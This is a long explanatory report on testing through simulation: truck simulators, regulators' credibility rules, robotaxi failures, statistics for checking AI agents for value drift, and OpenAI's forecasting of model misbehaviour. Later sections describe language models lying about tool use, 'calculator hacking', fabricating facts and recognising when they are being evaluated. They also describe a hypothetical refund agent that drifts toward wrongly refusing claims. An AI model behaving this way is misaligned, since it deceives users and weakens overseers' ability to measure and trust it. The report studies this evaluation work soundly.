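Waabi gets the score from paired tests. It recreates a real scene in the simulator, matching the appearance and behaviour of other road users, the weather and the light, and then compares the vehicle's paths in the two versions. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company records everything on a real drive, including the state of the driving software. It copies one moment into the simulator and lets the virtual truck drive on from there. The simulator also models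 the truck's momentum, gear changes and the tiny delays in its onboard computer.

Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, explains the score with the example of a truck travelling at 30 metres per second. She says that after the truck has moved 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. An error of 10 centimetres in 30 metres is 0.33%, which fits a score of 99.7%.

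Paired tests have an advantage over counting crashes because every pair yields a measurement, even on an uneventful stretch of motorway, so a few thousand short drives provide plenty of data. They also make the developer's claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Urtasun wants other companies to publish a comparable number, and Axios reports that they don't. Waymo told Axios only that internal benchmarks show its world model is the most realistic so far.

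Showing that a simulator matches the real crash rate is harder than showing that it matches a truck's path. No simulator can reproduce complex interactions for long, so Waabi restarts the comparison about every 20 seconds. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about two metres over the 600 metres the truck covers in that time. An error of that size hardly matters if it is along an empty road, but a sideways error would put the truck partly in the next lane.

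Waabi also describes 99.7% as an average. Suppose the simulator matches 99 of every 100 drives to 99.8% and the last one, an emergency, to only 90%. The average is still 99.7%, but the simulator is least accurate in the emergency, where accuracy matters most for the safety case. To rule this out, Waabi would have to report the scores for hard braking and near misses separately, along with the worst results.

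Paired tests also need a real drive to compare with. They can show that the simulator reproduces what happened, but there is no recording of what other drivers would have done if the truck had swerved. The score becomes weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy as a test moves further from the recording, and the crashes developers most want to simulate have usually never happened. The score also doesn't measure how often dangerous situations occur.

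Waabi devised the method, ran the tests and announced the result. Neither Axios nor Transport Topics reports that anyone outside the company has checked it. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of Wayve, a competing developer, told Transport Topics that a 99.7% match would be a strong result, but that its significance was unclear because Waabi had shared no technical details beyond a blog post. Waabi planned to make the simulator an important part of its case for removing the human from its trucks, but Urtasun said it would not be the only evidence. She argues that road tests would not be enough either, because trucks spend hundreds of miles on straight motorways where little goes wrong.

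### What regulators require before simulated results count

Under EU law, a manufacturer that uses simulation to get a fully automated vehicle approved must also show that the simulator is credible. Regulation 2022/1426 (published on EUR-Lex) sets out how to do this and also requires physical tests. In March 2026, the European Commission adopted an amendment that opened the way for unlimited sales of automated valet parking but left the credibility requirements unchanged. Other fully automated vehicles are still capped at 1,500 registrations per type a year.

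The manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" for the authority. The manufacturer must describe what the simulator is for and what it leaves out, record where the data came from, and keep every version of the simulator that produced results for the approval. It must also find out which inputs affect the results most, for example by changing tyre grip slightly and running the test again. It must then compare simulated with real results in scenarios that cover as much of the operational design domain as possible, and justify the difference it considers acceptable.

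The regulation also calls for manufacturers to separate uncertainty due to chance, which can only be estimated, from uncertainty due to not knowing how the world works, which better knowledge can reduce. This resembles the distinction between sampling error and simulator bias, although Zhao and colleagues classify those errors by whether more runs would shrink them. If the results remain uncertain, the manufacturer may have to add a safety margin.

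These rules contain no minimum score. The manufacturer proposes the measures and the threshold, and the authority judges whether the documents support them. The authority may choose to test the simulation tools physically, but it must conduct or witness physical tests of the car. Those tests can expose a crude error in the simulator but are too short to reveal a small bias in the rate of rare crashes. The test for staying in lane, for instance, has to last only five minutes.

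Road data collected after approval could fill part of this gap. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to the authorities without delay and other safety-related events once a year. An authority could compare these reports with the simulator's predictions. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend rechecking fidelity once the cars are in service.

The United Nations rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. They exist in two versions because countries approve vehicles under different legal systems. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted on 24 June, according to Sandhu and colleagues. The other, which is binding, is UN Regulation No. 185. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe both drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict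 pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about the technical regulation and adds that outside auditors would regularly review the manufacturer's safety management.

A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which lists the amendment as part of the text submitted for the June vote. Regulators in Europe and at the UN have therefore accepted the critics' main demand, that simulated results need supporting evidence, and have left the amount of evidence to case-by-case judgement.

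### What went wrong on real roads

Blaming the simulator for a well-known robotaxi failure requires knowing what the developer had simulated, even though such failures seem to confirm that simulation misses things. The developer may never have simulated the situation, in which case the scenario list was incomplete. The simulator may have made the situation too easy, which is simulator bias. Or the car may have failed the simulated test and the developer released it anyway. A developer could distinguish the first two by running the old software through a reconstruction of the event. If the simulated car fails as the real one did, the simulator was good enough and the scenario list was incomplete.

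The most serious case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to clear the lane after one. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change this behaviour. It estimated in its recall notice that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

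Koopman has this kind of event in mind, one too rare for a test fleet to meet and strange enough that engineers might not write a scenario for it. A simulator could not have revealed the fault if it stopped every run at the first contact, because the worst error came afterwards, or if it gave the software the pedestrian's exact position, because the real car had lost track of her. The recall explains the software's mistake, but it doesn't establish which of these gaps, if any, existed in Cruise's simulations.

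The case of Waymo and school buses is different because it involved a common situation rather than a rare one. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and in the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 occasions on which Waymo's cars had driven past one. The federal regulator opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The district also said that several of the violations came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. Waymo tests new versions in simulation before releasing them, so those later violations are stronger evidence against its tests than the first ones. They suggest the tests didn't reproduce whatever was causing the cars to drive on, although it isn't publicly known whether the fault lay in the simulated buses, the choice of scenarios or the pass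 mark.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were late.

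A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer 50 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 50 a minute, and a car that asks for help after half an hour waits another half hour for an answer. A simulator that tests one car at a time, with a remote worker always available, would pass every car in the fleet. Sifakis describes a similar failure, in which a group of self-driving cars blocked a junction for hours although each followed its program correctly. He concludes that testing agents one by one can't rule out harmful behaviour by many of them together.

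In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car's speed was measured but the human driver's was simulated, so how much the comparison counts in Waymo's favor depends on how closely the model matches what real drivers do outside a school.

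## Whether many short agent runs add up to one long deployment

Even with a perfect simulator, testers of AI agents would have to ask whether many short runs add up to one long deployment, a question that testers of cars can mostly ignore. Car developers can add up the miles of a whole fleet, provided that every car runs the same software and the risk per mile doesn't depend on how far the car has already driven. A hundred cars that each drive one mile then provide as much evidence as one car that drives a hundred. Kalra and Paddock relied on this when they spread 275 million miles over a hundred cars.

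Tyres wear, so driving a thousand new tyres for a mile each reveals little about a tyre with 30,000 miles on it. Value drift also comes with age or history. If a thousand refund agents each work for a week without drifting, testers have a thousand agent-weeks of exposure, but they may know very little about one agent in its sixth month.

### Constant risk and growing risk

Whether short runs add up to a long one depends on the hazard, the chance that something fails in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is constant, that chance doesn't depend on how long the agent has already run. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard roughly explained how often agents failed at 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He measured a task's length by the time a human would need. On this model, an agent with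 a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. If drift behaved like this, testers could pool agent-weeks just as developers pool miles.

Engineers use the Weibull distribution when the hazard may change with age. The chance of lasting until age t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ)

Here η is the age by which 63% have failed, and k determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant if k is 1, grows in proportion to age if k is 2, and grows with the square of age if k is 3. Luko and Neubauer (2021) report in *Building on Reliability* that parts which wear out commonly have a k between 1 and 4. If k is below 1, most failures come early, as with manufacturing defects.

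### How many one-week runs a test would need

Luko and Neubauer explain how to plan a test that a product passes only if no unit fails. Let T be the length of the deployment, t the length of each test run, R the share of agents that should last the full term, and C the confidence level. The required number of agents is

n = [ln(1 − C) / ln(R)] × (T/t)ᵏ

The part in square brackets is RAND's formula, with whole deployments in place of miles, and the rest corrects for the shorter runs. Under the Weibull model, an agent with a chance R of lasting T weeks has a chance R^((t/T)ᵏ) of lasting t weeks, which is much closer to 1 if k is large. Testers therefore need many more agents before a result with no failures is informative.

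Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of its agents will get through 26 weeks without drifting. Running every agent for the full term takes 299 agents, in line with the 298.1 in Luko and Neubauer's table. The other figures below are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements of real agents:

| Length of each run | Agents needed if k = 1 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 |
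|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7,750 | 201,000 | 5.2 million |
| 4 weeks | 1,940 | 12,600 | 81,900 |
| 13 weeks | 597 | 1,193 | 2,385 |
| 26 weeks | 299 | 299 | 299 |

If k is 1, the 7,750 one-week runs add up to the same exposure as the full-term runs, so pooling works. If k is 2, the one-week runs need 26 times as much exposure as the full-term runs, and if k is 3, they need 676 times as much. If k is 3, an agent with a 1% chance of drifting over 26 weeks has only about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of drifting in its first week.

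A test in which no agent drifts can be almost worthless if the developer guesses k wrong. Suppose the developer assumes that k is 1 and completes 7,750 one-week runs without any drift. If k is 2 instead, that result is still compatible with 23% of agents drifting within six months. If k is 3, it is compatible with nearly all of them drifting. As the software company ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests* points out, the developer can't detect the mistake from such a test, because without failures there are no failure times to compare with the assumption.

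Engineers often use the formula the other way, running fewer units for longer than the required life. ReliaSoft's *Parametric Binomial Reliability Demonstration Test* gives an example in which 15 units run for 1,232 hours to demonstrate 97% reliability at 1,000 hours, with 50% confidence and a k of 2. All of those units have passed 1,000 hours, whereas a developer who relies on one-week runs is making a claim about ages that none of its test agents has reached.

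The formula also assumes that some risk exists from the start. Suppose the refund agent's notes fill up in week five, and it begins to condense them into general rules. If drift starts only when the agent does this, a million runs of one week, or even four, would show no drift, but a few six-week runs might.

### What is known about how the risk changes

The closest data on k are about agents failing at tasks, not about their values changing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a later analysis put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and that Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If drift behaved the same way, about 2,100 to 5,600 one-week runs would be enough for the developer in the example.

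Zhao (not the Zhao of the scenario-testing papers) argues that these data can't show how the risk changes within a task. The rate in a mixed group can fall even if no member becomes safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of refund agents work for managers who praise firmness and have a 20% chance of drifting each week, while the others have a 0.1% chance. In the first week, 2.1% of all the agents drift. By week 26, nearly all the agents in the first group have drifted, and the weekly rate among agents that haven't yet drifted is down to 0.11%, although no agent's own risk has changed. Zhao shows that the usual curves of success against task length are even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

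Repeating the same task can help separate these explanations. If the runs are independent and the Weibull model holds within each task, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. A drift test would give two copies of the agent the same shop, claims and manager. The chance that two ten-week runs both stay free of drift would then equal that of one 20-week run if k is 1, or one run of about 14 weeks if k is 2.

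Zhao applied this method to results published by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For five leading models in METR's first set of results, the estimates pointed to a rising risk, but in the newer set the result depended on how METR had determined how long the tasks take people. Tasks that take people equally long may differ in difficulty in ways that produce the same pattern. Zhao therefore wants experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. These are easier to run for drift, because researchers can copy an agent at the end of each simulated week and test the copy without adding anything to the original's notes.

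Research on long conversations also gives reason to doubt that the risk is constant. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which used a Weibull model to predict when language models first give inconsistent answers in long conversations, found that the risk changed over time. Inconsistency was especially likely after abrupt changes of subject and less likely after gradual ones. If drift works similarly, the pace of events matters as well as their number, and a test that skips an agent's quiet weeks could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one.

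Testers can estimate risk over the period they observe without choosing a value of k. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a separate risk of the agent's first claim for each step of a 20-step episode. An agent that makes no claim counts only as having lasted at least 20 steps. This method can capture a risk that rises and then falls, but it provides no estimate beyond step 20.

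### How engineers speed up ageing

Manufacturers also often need to know how long a product will last before they have time to find out by observation. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of satellite parts that must last 10 or 15 years, which engineers may have only eight months to test. In accelerated life testing, engineers make products age faster and use the results to estimate how long they would last under normal use. Kalra and Paddock suggested this method as one possible supplement to road tests.

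The simplest way to compress a long deployment is to cut out idle time. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median life falls to about ten months, if the number of loads the bearing can survive stays the same. Similarly, at 100 claims a week and five seconds per claim, a compressed run of the refund agent covers 26 weeks of work in 3.6 hours, about 1,200 times faster than real use.

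The best argument for compressed runs is that the agent still does all 26 weeks of its work. If drift depends only on the number and order of the agent's interactions, each run counts as a full deployment. Testers can then use the last row of the table, whatever k is, and they need 299 runs instead of millions. This assumption about drift may be more reasonable for software than for many machines, because a saved file doesn't wear out while idle.

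But the speed of the test can affect the result. A toaster has to cool down between test cycles, or the accumulated heat changes how many cycles it lasts. For an agent, the equivalent of cooling down may be the end of a session. In normal use, the refund agent might start each morning with only its notes. If testers give it six months of claims in one uninterrupted conversation, it can still see all its earlier decisions. It might drift because the conversation is so long, or stay consistent because it can look back at its first decisions. To reproduce normal use, testers would have to end the session as often as the shop does. They would also have to hold back each complaint until the agent has handled a realistic number of further claims, since a real customer may take weeks to object.

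Escobar and Meeker also mention photocopier parts that last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would make them look more durable than they are. Engineers can check for this by testing at two or more speeds. They often assume that running a product s times faster makes it age sᵖ times faster, and they estimate p from the results. Suppose running the refund agent ten times faster makes it drift only eight times sooner, which gives p = 0.90. At 1,200 times normal speed, the afternoon would then equal about 13 weeks of use instead of 26. If k is 2, the developer would need 1,193 compressed runs instead of 299.

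That calculation takes a pattern measured at ten times normal speed and extends it to a speed 120 times higher than that. Escobar and Meeker quote the engineer Evans's warning that acceleration factors of ten are reasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". Their review includes a factor of 491 for one electronic component, but that factor is based on a well-studied relationship between temperature and chemical reactions. Researchers have no comparable theory of how compression affects an agent.

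### Adding pressure without changing the failure

Engineers also speed up failures by increasing stress, such as heat or voltage. For the refund agent, testers could have the manager praise firmness every day instead of once a month. Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that the test must cause the same kind of failure as normal use. In one test of light-emitting diodes, the highest temperature and current together caused a new kind of failure, and the engineers who initially included those results got physically impossible lifetime estimates. Daily praise might similarly lead the agent to treat firmness as shop policy, in which case the extra refusals would not be value drift.

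Extra stress can also change k. *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design* (2026) models both Weibull parameters as varying with the stress on the product. Escobar and Meeker report that in metal fatigue, lifetimes typically vary less at high stress, which corresponds to a larger k. Testers who used that k for normal conditions could overestimate how long the metal would last before its first failures. So even a precise estimate of k from agents under heavy pressure might be wrong for ordinary deployments.

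Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning*, recommend a safer combination of tests for parts of artificial heart valves. Engineers should overload some parts until they break and check that they break where the stress analysis predicted. Other parts should survive the full design life under the strains of normal use, so the main claim doesn't depend on extrapolation. In their example, the design life is 600 million cycles, or about 16 years of heartbeats at 70 a minute.

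A test programme for agents could follow the same plan. Researchers would put some agents under extra pressure until they drifted, then read the agents' notes to see how it happened. They would let other agents work through full deployments at normal speed and pressure, and compare any that drifted with the first group. If the notes changed in the same way in both groups, the tests under pressure would be more credible.

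### Learning k from long runs

If testers already know k, they can use runs that cover only part of a deployment. A developer might run one generation of agents for the full 26 weeks, estimate k, and use it to interpret shorter tests of the next generation. Shorter tests would help because a full-term test takes six months at normal speed, and the developer may have a new model by then.

The estimate of k has to be precise if the runs are very short. If the estimate from the long runs is 2, give or take 0.2, the required number of one-week runs is between about 105,000 and 387,000. The required number of 13-week runs is between about 1,040 and 1,370. Halving the length of a test is therefore much less risky than cutting it to a twenty-sixth.

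If drift is rare, that precision requires many runs, because only the agents that drift provide information about how the risk changes with age. The margin of error on k at 95% confidence is then roughly 1.96/√d times the estimate, where d is the number of agents that drift. A 10% margin requires about 384 drifted agents. If 1% of agents drift in six months, the developer would need more than 38,000 full-term runs to estimate k, while 299 could test the agents directly.

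The developer would need fewer full-term runs if it studied agents that drift more often, such as older models. If half of them drifted, fewer than a thousand runs would probably be enough. The developer would then have to show that the new model has the same k, even though it had presumably changed the model to make drift less likely.

### Runs that share a source

A thousand runs provide a thousand separate tests only if they don't share gaps. In a compressed run, a language model might write the customers' claims and the manager's messages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this model never writes the kind of message that causes drift. An agent that would drift in real use then has at least a 20% chance of passing, however many runs the testers add, so they can't claim more than 80% confidence.

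The correlated tests that Salako and Zhao studied for cars were less of an obstacle, because testers could compensate by driving further. Testers of AI agents need histories from another source. If a second generator also had a one in five chance of missing the trigger, independently of the first, the chance that both missed it would be 4%. But two language models trained on much the same text may well miss the same things. Records from real shops would be a better second source, because no single model wrote them.

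Runs can also resemble one another because they start from the same state. If two copies of an agent receive identical claims and the model's answers contain little randomness, the second run mostly repeats the first. Zhao warns that similarities between runs launched together can bias the estimate of k, usually making the risk seem to rise more steeply than it does. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this bias if the batches are independent.

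### Each learning agent is a different version

When a developer updates a car's software, the count of miles for the new version starts at zero, but the whole fleet then adds to it. Waymo's cars drive 17 million miles a month, so if they all received an update at once, they could drive more than half a million miles on the new version in its first day.

Agents that learn separately become less alike as they gain experience. A thousand refund agents may start with the same model and no notes. After a week, each has different notes and is, in effect, a different version of the agent with a week of experience. Adding up their weeks doesn't give any one version a longer record.

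Testers can still pool whole deployments. Zhao and colleagues ask whether tests of cars should count failures per trip or per mission instead of per scenario, and an agent's equivalent of a trip or mission is a whole deployment. If 299 deployments of the right kind end without drift, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that drift would occur in fewer than 1% of similar deployments. This is useful to a developer or an insurer with thousands of customers, but a shop owner who wants to know whether the shop's own agent can still be trusted in August needs someone to check that agent.

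Replacing the model during a deployment makes the count even harder. If the shop switches to a newer model in week 13, the new model has no experience of the shop but starts with three months of the old model's notes. A test that starts the new model with empty notes would miss any problem that the old notes cause.

### Deciding when an agent has drifted

A developer of self-driving cars can count crashes with a reported injury or a deployed airbag, but value drift has no agreed event to count. Suppose the share of claims that the refund agent wrongly refuses has risen by 0.02n² percentage points after n weeks. The increase reaches two points in week 10, five in week 16 and 13.5 in week 26. The agent drifts in its fourth month if drift means an increase of five points, but doesn't drift at all during the deployment if it means 15. Two laboratories that chose different thresholds could therefore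 run the same test and report opposite results.

If an agent behaves differently on the last day of a one-week run, the run can't show whether the change would have lasted. Researchers who use short runs may therefore mistake temporary changes for drift, and they may also miss changes that take months to develop.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of diodes that dimmed gradually, in which a diode counted as failed once its light output fell to 60% of the original level. None had reached that point when the test ended, so the engineers fitted a line to each diode's decline to predict when it would fail. Researchers could track an agent's refusal rate the same way and get useful data from every run. They would still have to agree on a threshold, and a line fitted to an agent's first weeks would miss a change that began later.

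A crash is usually obvious, but testers have to infer drift from a sample of decisions, so some stable agents will seem to have changed by chance. If testers wrongly flag only 1% of stable agents, a test with 299 agents has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. If the test allows no failures, almost every developer would fail it, even with agents that never drifted.

Falk and Meeker show that a test that allows a few failures takes more units but gives a good product a better chance of passing. For the developer in the example, a test that allows one drifted agent needs 473 full-term runs instead of 299. If one agent in a thousand really drifts, and the check makes no mistakes, the chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer would usually fail even this test, so researchers would also have to repeat the check on any agent it flagged.

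Even a reliable measurement needs a baseline. Self-driving cars can be compared with the human crash rate, but no comparable figure exists for how often a clerk who handles refunds comes to put costs before fairness, so the 99% target in the example is arbitrary. Standard tests for agents don't provide a baseline either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers on the related subject of attacks on agents and found that none of the benchmarks covered threats that build up across sessions.

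A company could create a human benchmark by giving the same claims to clerks and agents for six months, with the same managers and checks. Or it could compare each new agent with the previous one, which requires no human data. But if it accepts every version that is at most 5% more likely to drift than the one before, the tenth new version could be 63% more likely to drift than the original.

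## Whether simulated deployments predict how language models behave in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating how often a new model will misbehave in use. After the release, they compare the estimate with the real rate. Critics of driving simulators ask for this kind of check, but car developers can hardly carry it out because crashes are so rare. Chatbot misbehaviour is common enough to measure, and the 20 behaviours that the researchers tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred at rates between 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

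### Replaying a conversation up to the last message

Suppose a user has been discussing a mortgage with GPT-5.2 and asks in her third message what the monthly payment would be. To test GPT-5.4, OpenAI deletes GPT-5.2's answer to that question and everything after it, then has GPT-5.4 write a new answer. OpenAI does this with a random sample of recent conversations, so each kind of request appears in the test about as often as it did in use.

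An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. Another language model, the grader, then checks every answer for known kinds, such as "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. If the grader finds this in 10 of 100,000 answers, the forecast is the same rate in real conversations. Once people are using GPT-5.4, OpenAI runs the same grader on those conversations.

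This is log replay, since the user's messages and the old model's earlier answers stay as recorded. The test ends after one reply from the new model, so OpenAI avoids an equivalent of the false collisions in replayed traffic but can't see what a bad answer would have led to. This hardly matters for many of the tracked behaviours, such as inventing a fact, because the answer itself is already a failure.

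The random sample also gives OpenAI an operational profile taken from real use, which scenario libraries lack. The profile leaves out business customers, software that connects to the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 behaviours involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involve some form of deception. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulator. The model was already in use by then, but they did not look at the real rates until the next day.

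OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for the three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

The correlation overstates how much the simulation helps prediction, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and result. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87.

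These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

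The method's best result was for lying about tools, which became three times as common. The forecast was within 5% of the real rate. The method did worst on calculator hacking. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall by 85%, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

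The researchers had also registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a much simpler one, which assumed that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The results did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 11 behaviours and worse for nine, but on average its forecasts fitted the real counts slightly less well. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation would have beaten the simpler forecast if fabricated facts, which it forecast badly, were left out. In an earlier version of the analysis, an error in copying GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour had favoured the simulation. The researchers found the mistake after seeing the results and published the less favourable figure.

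However, assuming that nothing changes is a poor way to anticipate trouble, because it never predicts an increase. The simulation does better, predicting the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing method, Challenging Prompts, was right in 7 of them. It reuses requests that led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers only nine kinds of harmful content. In three of its six misses, it predicted no change because neither the old nor the new model had written anything extremist in response to the prompts.

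When the real change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14, both close to guessing. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the simulation's overall result of 20 out of 27, or 74%, is the fairer summary. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate for large changes but not that the simulation failed to beat the old rates.

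The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because they ran the test afterwards and the behaviour was fairly common. But noticing that a model sometimes misuses its browser is easier than predicting how often it will do so, and the forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of those made for GPT-5.4.

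### Why the researchers blame the simulated environment

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Let r(5.4 → 5.2) be its simulated rate in GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) its simulated rate in its own, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

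r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket compares two sets of conversations, using the same model and simulator for both, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures simulator bias plus sampling error.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low.

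Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search made weeks later may return different results. Calculator hacking involves the browser, so a small difference in how the browser worked could have made the hacking much rarer, although the study doesn't establish that this happened.

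OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. By July 2026, it had some support for that view. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, repeated the same-model comparison with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

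The improvements changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. A developer that keeps changing its simulator may never build a long record of tested forecasts.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with real use. As with two versions of driving software, the ratio of the two simulated rates is correct only if the simulator's bias changes both by the same factor.

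Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using the public chats, they identified the better of two models 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Developers of language models have to worry that a model will behave more carefully because it has recognised a test. This isn't usually a concern with driving systems, though they may react to flaws in simulated images.

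Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of graders or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
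|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The gap between simulation and traditional tests is so large that the details of the measurement hardly matter. Real conversations lack the obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

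The small gap between simulation and real use is harder to interpret because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model in a forecast has to continue another model's. A capable model might notice that it would not have written the earlier answers, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

Both kinds of suspicious reasoning were also less common in the simulation than in real use. In a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked which situations lead a model to mention a test. An unsigned reply gave the example of surprises, such as tool errors or a file that someone has edited since the model last read it, and suggested that these explain the lower rate in the simulation. If that is right, the rate is lower partly because the simulation is unrealistic and has too few surprises. Williams and colleagues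 report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

The problem may be worse with newer models. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentions evaluation in its reasoning much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests much less useful. Replaying real conversations might avoid some of this, but the published comparison with real use covers only GPT-5.2.

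The problem would be harder in a compressed run of the refund agent. The first claims could come from real records, but someone would have to invent the customers' replies to the agent's new decisions, and each invented reply would give the agent another chance to recognise the test.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are a better comparison for long deployments than chatbots. One request can lead an agent to make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files, running programs and contacting servers. Researchers can't easily recreate everything the agent would have encountered, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

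OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write what each tool would have returned. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the recording of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some online services.

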